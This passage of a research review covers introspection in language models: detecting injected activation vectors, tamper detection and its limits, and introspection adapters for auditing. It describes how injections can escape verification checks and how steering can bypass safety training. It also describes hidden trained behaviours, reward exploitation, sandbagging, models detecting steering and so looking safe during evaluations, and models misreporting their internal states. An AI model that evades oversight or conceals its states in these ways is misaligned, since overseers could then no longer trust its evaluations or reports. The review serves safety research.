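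Thompson and colleagues found little sign that training a model to detect injections also teaches it to name the injected concepts. They trained one adapter only to detect injections and another to detect and name them. The detection-only adapter detected every injection of a new concept but named only 2.6% of the concepts correctly, compared with 0% for the original model.

Neither adapter significantly improved the model's control over its activations. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about a concept, and compared how strongly its activations represented the concept. Training also didn't seem to help the model answer questions about an injected concept's properties. Asked whether the concept was living or nonliving, the detection-trained model answered "living" for all six examples, including concrete and spears. The model trained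 to name concepts sometimes named the concept instead of answering the question, such as when it was asked for the opposite of "champions" and answered "champions".

These last tests used only a few examples each, and naming the concept may have been a habit from training. Still, a model that could examine an injected concept should be able to do more than name it. Thompson and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to detect and identify injections may have little to do with modelling its own mind.

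Hahami and colleagues report more encouraging results from training their smallest model to locate injections. They then asked it which of two sentences had the stronger injection, a task it had not trained on. Its average score rose from 30.2% before training to 52.2% after, but guessing would give 50%, so the trained model was hardly better than chance overall. The score before training is odd, because a model that chooses the weaker injection 70% of the time is responding to strength, but in the wrong direction. The trained model scored 100% at its best setting, so it must have scored below chance at others. It may have learned to use strength in some settings, but it did not learn a general ability to compare injections.

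The vector trained for Gemma made it worse at a related task, recognizing prefilled replies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a test with 1,900 examples in which Gemma had to say whether it had written an earlier reply or someone had prefilled it. With the vector, Gemma recognized 16.1% of prefills, down from 36.3%, and its false alarm rate fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. These rates correspond to a drop in d' from about 1.24 to 0.88, so Gemma became worse at telling prefilled replies from its own, not just less likely to suspect a prefill. Its ability to detect hallucinations in other text hardly changed.

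The researchers attribute the decline to the short, confident target answers used in training. With the vector, Gemma's answers to reasoning questions were about half as long, and it less often acknowledged hints that had changed its answer. Training on longer answers and a wider range of tasks might transfer better. For now, failed transfer is good evidence that these training methods don't produce a broad gain, but weak evidence about what models can do without them. Kornell and colleagues rewarded their monkeys for good bets and left the animals to work out how to make them. Fine-tuning instead specifies the exact answer to a narrow question, which makes a narrow solution more likely.

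Training for detection can also damage behaviour that a model learned earlier. Rivera and Africa found that their trained models were easier to steer towards wrong answers, so detecting an alteration evidently doesn't enable a model to resist it. One model also became less reliable at refusing harmful requests, even without steering. The ordinary instructions in the training data did not prevent this damage. But Gemma's trained vector had little effect on refusals, so the amount of damage seems to depend on the training method.

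### Tests for a trained detector

A detector that works on new concepts may still depend on other features of its training. The most obvious shortcut is to answer yes to any question during an injection. Thompson and colleagues found that their smaller adapters were generally more prone to this than their largest, which detected injections at least as accurately. A small adapter therefore does not necessarily indicate that training has drawn out an existing ability, because a simple bias also needs few weights.

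| Change from training | Results so far |
|---|---|
| New concepts | All of these trained models detect or locate some of them, though success varies by model. |
| New layers | Rivera and Africa report reliable detection for injections between 50% and 83% of the way through the network. When Hahami and colleagues trained the smallest Llama only at layer 3, its average score across layers was 28.2%, compared with 60.6% after training at varied layers. |
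| New strengths | Most tests reuse strengths from training, so they say little about weaker or stronger injections. |
| New ways of building vectors | Rivera and Africa found that detection carries over to vectors that point in nearly the same direction as those used in training, but falls to about zero for some others of equal length. |
| Unrelated questions during an injection | Thompson and colleagues found the least bias towards yes in their largest adapter. |
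| Clamping in place of adding | No published test of these detectors appears to exist. |
| Odd text without an alteration | No published test of these detectors appears to exist. |

The failure on some vectors may partly result from the training data. Rivera and Africa trained their models to answer "no injection" when the added vector was random. This discourages models from reporting meaningless noise, but it also teaches them to ignore a real alteration. A model trained this way detects only alterations that resemble its concept vectors.

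Clamping would be a useful test because a clamped feature can stay within its natural range. A detector trained on added vectors might have trouble with clamping, just as the model trained by Tang and colleagues had trouble with feature values that the researchers had set.

The more urgent gap is the lack of tests on odd text alone. Rivera and Africa tested misleading text together with an injection, for example by claiming to inject one concept while injecting another, but this can't show whether odd text causes false alarms when nothing is injected. The control trials in training mostly pair normal activations with ordinary prompts, so a model could learn to report anything unusual. Experimenters could add prompts full of typos or repeated statements to the training data, with "no" as the target answer. They would then need to test the model on a different kind of odd text, such as a sudden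 change of language, to see whether it had learned to tell odd text from altered activations or had only learned the examples.

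## Use for tamper detection and honest self-report

Whether detection is useful outside the laboratory depends on who might alter a running model, how often they do it, and what other checks exist.

### Who could alter a running model

Someone who only chats with a model cannot inject a vector into it, because steering requires white-box access, meaning access to the network's internal numbers (*Genesis Steering*, 2026). Only the developer, the company that hosts the model, or an intruder who has broken into either one's systems could do so.

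Developers already alter activations for legitimate reasons, such as suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. A host may be a separate company that runs an open model on its own hardware and sells access to it. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists changes such a host could make secretly: lowering the numerical precision to cut costs, fine-tuning the model to introduce a bias, or adding a hidden prompt. A host could also inject vectors, which *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) warns can bypass safety training without retraining. *TensorCommitments* (2026) considers intruders, including compromised servers and malicious code in the software that runs the model.

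In most of these cases, whoever alters the activations can also rewrite the model's reply before the user sees it. This applies both to a host that injects a vector and to an intruder with code in the serving software. A warning from the model is therefore most useful when the alteration is accidental or when the person responsible doesn't expect the model to report it.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an accidental bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The bug was in the step that draws a token from the model's probabilities, after the network has computed them, so the activations would have contained nothing unusual until the odd characters became part of the text.

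### What outside checks can do

The simplest outside check is to compute a hash of the model's weights, a short code derived from the file, and compare it with a published one. This detects swapped or retrained weights but not an injection, which does not change the weights.

A stronger check is to repeat the computation. In TOPLOC, the host stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the 128 largest activations in the last layer for every 32 new tokens. A checker runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. In tests by Ong and colleagues, this method caught every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. An injection should usually be detectable too, since it changes the activations that reach the last layer.

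But a dishonest host could generate the reply with an injection, run the text through the unaltered model, and submit the fingerprints from the second run. Karvonen and colleagues point out that these fingerprints prove only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. Their alternative fixes the random numbers used to sample tokens and checks whether a trusted copy of the model would have sampled the same tokens. Over 98% of tokens match when the host is honest, but many would not match if an injection had changed the model's words. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that the host record activations between blocks of layers and that the client recompute selected blocks in a protected part of a processor.

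All of these methods need a trusted copy of the model, or at least of the layers under test. Users of a closed model have no such copy and must rely on the developer or an auditor.

A developer or honest host can also train a probe to recognize alterations. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) compared probes with self-reports directly. Ferrara altered parts of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, for example by scaling activations or adding noise, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, where AUROC is the chance that a random altered trial scores higher than a random unaltered one, and 0.5 is guessing. In the two models examined most closely, a linear probe on the same activations classified 95.8% and 75.0% of new trials correctly, and it made no mistakes at the last layer before the answer.

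Ferrara concludes that the information is present in the model but does not appear in what it says. His result doesn't hold for every model and alteration, since larger models have reported injected concepts, and most of his alterations contain no foreign concept to notice. The probe also did better partly because it had been trained on labelled examples. When he fine-tuned one of the models on such examples, it classified all 200 new trials correctly.

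*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) also found that a model's internal state revealed tampering better than its answers did. In the study, an attacker's instructions in the prompt made a medical model leave out disease findings. A judge flagged 49 of 50 such cases when it saw a verbal description of the model's internal state, compared with 2 of 50 when it saw only the model's answer. Because the attacker altered the prompt, the study doesn't show that the same method would catch an injection made directly into the model's internal state.

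| Check | What the checker needs | How an injection could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified weights | The file and a published hash | It doesn't change the weights |
| Recomputed activations | The host's records and a trusted copy | The host submits records from a clean second run |
| Recomputed tokens | The random seed and a trusted copy | It is too weak to change the words |
| Trained probe | Live activations and labelled examples | It differs from the examples |
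| The model's own report | A conversation with the model | The model misses it, denies it or never gets asked |

Song and colleagues require an introspective report to be more reliable than any process a third party could run with the same amount of compute. A developer who can read the activations can run a probe with almost no compute, and probes have so far done better than models not trained for the task. A user with only a chat window has no check other than the model's report, so even a weak signal could help. Probes find correlations, however, and *Don't Ask* (2026) notes that an accurate probe may read a direction the model doesn't use. It also notes that self-reports could serve as independent evidence. Someone would first have to establish that those reports are reliable.

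### How many alarms would be real

Suppose someone alters 1 session in 1,000, and the model reports 20% of alterations, as Lindsey found for Claude Opus 4.1 at its best setting. His 100 control trials without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If p is the share of altered sessions, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

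A million sessions would include 1,000 altered ones, and the model would report 200 of them.

| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 200 | 29,970 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 999 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | about 100 | 67% |

At a false-alarm rate of 3%, an investigator would look into about 150 alarms for every real one. At 1 in 10,000, two-thirds of the alarms would be real. Showing that a model's rate is that low takes about 30,000 clean trials with no alarms, since a model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have about a 5% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰) of producing none. The trials would also have to resemble real use. Repeating one control prompt 30,000 times would measure only that prompt, and changing just the trial number was enough to make Gemma claim a thought about apples.

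Even with so few false alarms, the model would miss 800 of the 1,000 altered sessions. Asking repeatedly would mostly add false alarms, because a model misses some concepts every time. Even if the answers were independent, asking ten times per session would raise the hit rate to 89% but lower the share of alarms that are real to 47%.

In *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025), training raises the hit rate far more, to 95.5% in the best model. That model gave no false alarms, but it was tested on only 125 clean trials, so its true false alarm rate could still be 2.4%. At that rate, under 4% of its alarms would be real. Another model in the paper, Gemma 2 9B, gave no false alarms in the main results but gave them on 4% to 6% of clean trials in a separate test of where to inject.

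Training a model to detect tampering can also weaken its other abilities. The same Gemma model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0% after training. Applying the trained change at 70% strength brought the score back up to 66.5% but lowered detection from 95% to 77%. The Qwen models' scores fell less.

All of these rates apply only when someone asks the model about tampering. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* tested edited conversations and found that fewer than 1% of ordinary continuations mentioned tampering, even in models that could detect it when asked. A monitoring system would have to ask in every session it covers, preferably in a copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't affect the reply to the user. To test for an injection, the copy must also keep the original cache or run under the same alteration.

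### When the alteration changes the report

A model's report on tampering comes from the same network that was altered, so the tampering may also affect the report. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), researchers injected vectors associated with a model's hidden behaviour while the model answered 12 questions about itself. The injection led one model to name its behaviour on three more questions and another to name it on seven fewer.

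Those changes were side effects, but an attacker who knows that the model might report an alteration could try to prevent the report, either by suppressing it directly or by choosing a kind of alteration the model tends to miss. Detection rates from experiments in which nobody tries to hide the injection are therefore closer to an upper limit for attacks by a competent adversary. This is less of a problem with accidental alterations, because nobody is trying to hide them.

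Detecting an alteration also doesn't undo it, as the trained detectors showed. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal behind the report never feeds back into the rest of the computation, and that models would need separate training to answer correctly despite an injection. Until models can do that, someone outside the model has to act on the report.

### What a denial is worth

If a model reports a fifth of injections and never gives a false alarm, it will deny noticing anything in 80% of sessions with an injection and in all sessions without one. A denial should therefore lower a prior estimate of the chance of an injection from 1 in 1,000 to 0.8 in 1,000, or from 50% to 44%.

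A denial is even weaker evidence if training has taught the model to deny having internal states, because the model may then give the same answer whatever its network has detected. Models can carry a detection signal that fades before the last layer, and Gemma reported many more injections after researchers removed its refusal direction. In Ferrara's tests, Qwen2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial he could score, but with less confidence after an alteration. From the confidence alone, an observer could pick the altered trial out of a pair 64.7% of the time. Anyone who relies on self-reports should therefore record confidence and logits as well as words. Some internal activity may not show up in any of these, since Anthropic found that Claude can report one small set of its representations much better than the rest.

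As in the capitals example, a correct detection does not show that the details reported with it are accurate. When Lindsey injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 reported the concept and added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly in its processing. It also claimed emotional reactions after injections related to shutdown and appreciation. The experiment cannot verify any of these added details.

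Models also tend to attribute anomalies to familiar causes. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) replaced a word in a model's answer while the model was still writing it. All 19 models assigned lower probabilities to the text after the swap, so the swap had registered. Almost none reported tampering, though, and those that commented on the strange word attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. An investigator who asked such a model what had happened would get a plausible but wrong explanation.

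### Getting models to disclose what they have learned

Self-reports have been more useful for finding out what fine-tuning has taught a model. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of an open model, each to have a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding mistakes when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single low-rank adapter that, when added to any of these copies, makes it describe its own behaviour. A second stage, preference training, rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

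The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and extra training not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model with one auditing tool and submitted ten guesses, any of which could count as a success. With the adapter, the agent succeeded 59% of the time. The next-best tool reached 53%, and the best tool that reads a model's internals reached 44%. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

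The adapter also helped with models unlike those it was trained on. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to nine models fine-tuned on encrypted text to answer harmful requests in code, as an attacker might do. Over several attempts, it identified the removal of refusals in seven. Another model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. The adapter revealed 16 of that model's 52 known behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never revealed their underlying aim of getting high scores.

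The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. On models without the trained behaviours, it tends to falsely report one from its training set. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that did underperform, and in 15.8% of answers from models that did not.

That rate is less of a problem for auditing than for a tamper alarm. A learned behaviour persists in the weights, so an auditor can test a claimed behaviour with prompts that should trigger it. An injection may last for only one reply, and a claim about it can't be tested afterwards unless someone has saved the activations or can recompute them.

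The adapter also differs from Lindsey's prompt in what it tests. Shenoy and colleagues distinguish reports of lasting traits from reports of current states, and they trained the adapter only for the first. Success on AuditBench is therefore no evidence that a model with the adapter would notice a vector injected in the middle of a conversation. They also do not claim that the adapter produces introspection in a strict sense, although very small adapters worked fairly well, which suggests that the model could already access the information.

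### Evaluations that steer the model

Safety researchers sometimes steer a model by injecting or subtracting vectors, for instance to see how it behaves when it does not represent its situation as a test. These experiments usually assume that the model can't detect the steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa argue that this assumption is no longer safe, since a few rounds of fine-tuning were enough to teach detection and some models can do it without fine-tuning. Steering is rare in normal use, so a model that detects it has good evidence that it is being tested. Subtracting a vector to suppress evaluation awareness could therefore restore that awareness, because the model may notice the subtraction.

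Suppose a model behaves badly in 10% of cases when it doesn't notice steering, and never when it does. If it notices a fifth of the time, the evaluation will measure 8%, which is a tolerable error. If it notices 95% of the time, the evaluation will measure 0.5% and the model will look safe. The error is small at the rates found in models not trained to detect steering, but it would be serious at the rates training can already achieve.

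This is a worst case, and none of the detection experiments shows a model changing its behaviour strategically because it noticed steering. There is some evidence of simpler interference. Llama 3.3 70B occasionally returns to the topic while researchers steer it away, and McKenzie and colleagues found that telling it to stop whenever it noticed itself going off topic raised the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%. An ordinary instruction in an evaluation prompt could therefore change how well the steering works. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that such resistance could protect a model against an attacker but could equally weaken steering that makes it safer, because the model cannot tell the two apart.

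To measure these effects, evaluators can ask separate copies of the model, under the same steering, whether they detect tampering, and look for internal signs of detection in case the answers don't reveal it. They can also compare the model's behaviour under the intended vector with its behaviour under unrelated vectors that disturb the network about as much. If the model also behaves better under the unrelated vectors, this may be partly because it notices the disturbance. Ferrara recommends matching vectors by their effect on the output, because a random vector of equal length usually does less damage.

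### Benefits and risks of introspective models

Lindsey sees clear benefits in reliable introspection, since a model could report how uncertain it is, point out gaps in its reasoning and explain its actions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that people could question models about their internal states as well as examine them from outside, if the link between state and report holds beyond the artificial case of injection. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* goes further and argues for training models to explain themselves. On this view, a model that has to act in line with short explanations becomes more predictable, and users could correct it by telling it what to change.

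The same ability could make a model harder to oversee. Lindsey is concerned that a model might recognize that its goals differ from those its developers intended, and then report its internal states selectively or misdescribe them. Interpretability researchers might then spend less time studying mechanisms and more time building "lie detectors" to check what models report about themselves. A milder problem, which involves no bad intentions, is that people who see a model report some of its states accurately may trust its reports about states that nobody has checked.

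Whether better introspection makes models safer depends on whether outside checks improve with it. If a model's report can be compared with a probe or a recomputation, a false report is informative because it shows that the model's words and activations disagree. Without such a check, better introspection would mainly make the reports more convincing. Current results give little support to either the hopes or the fears about introspection, since models not trained to detect injections miss most of them, and trained models have learned a narrow task.

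### Self-reports and AI welfare

Some people also want to use self-reports to judge whether AI systems have experiences or interests that matter morally. Comșa and Shanahan note that people usually connect such reports with consciousness when humans make them. That connection is disputed even for humans. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a split between people who think introspection is closely related to consciousness and people who consider it an elaborate illusion.

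Lindsey says the importance of his results depends on the theory of consciousness. Evidence that a model represents its own mental states would matter to philosophers who hold that a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in it, but would matter little to those who think consciousness requires a biological body. He allows that his findings might count as evidence of access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and report. They don't bear directly on whether the model has subjective experience, and he advises against strong conclusions.

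Injection experiments can still improve this debate modestly. If a model says it is distressed, researchers can alter the relevant activations and see whether the statement changes. A statement that stays the same whatever they do is probably a habit of speech. The same is true of a model's statement that it feels nothing, particularly if its developers trained it to say so.
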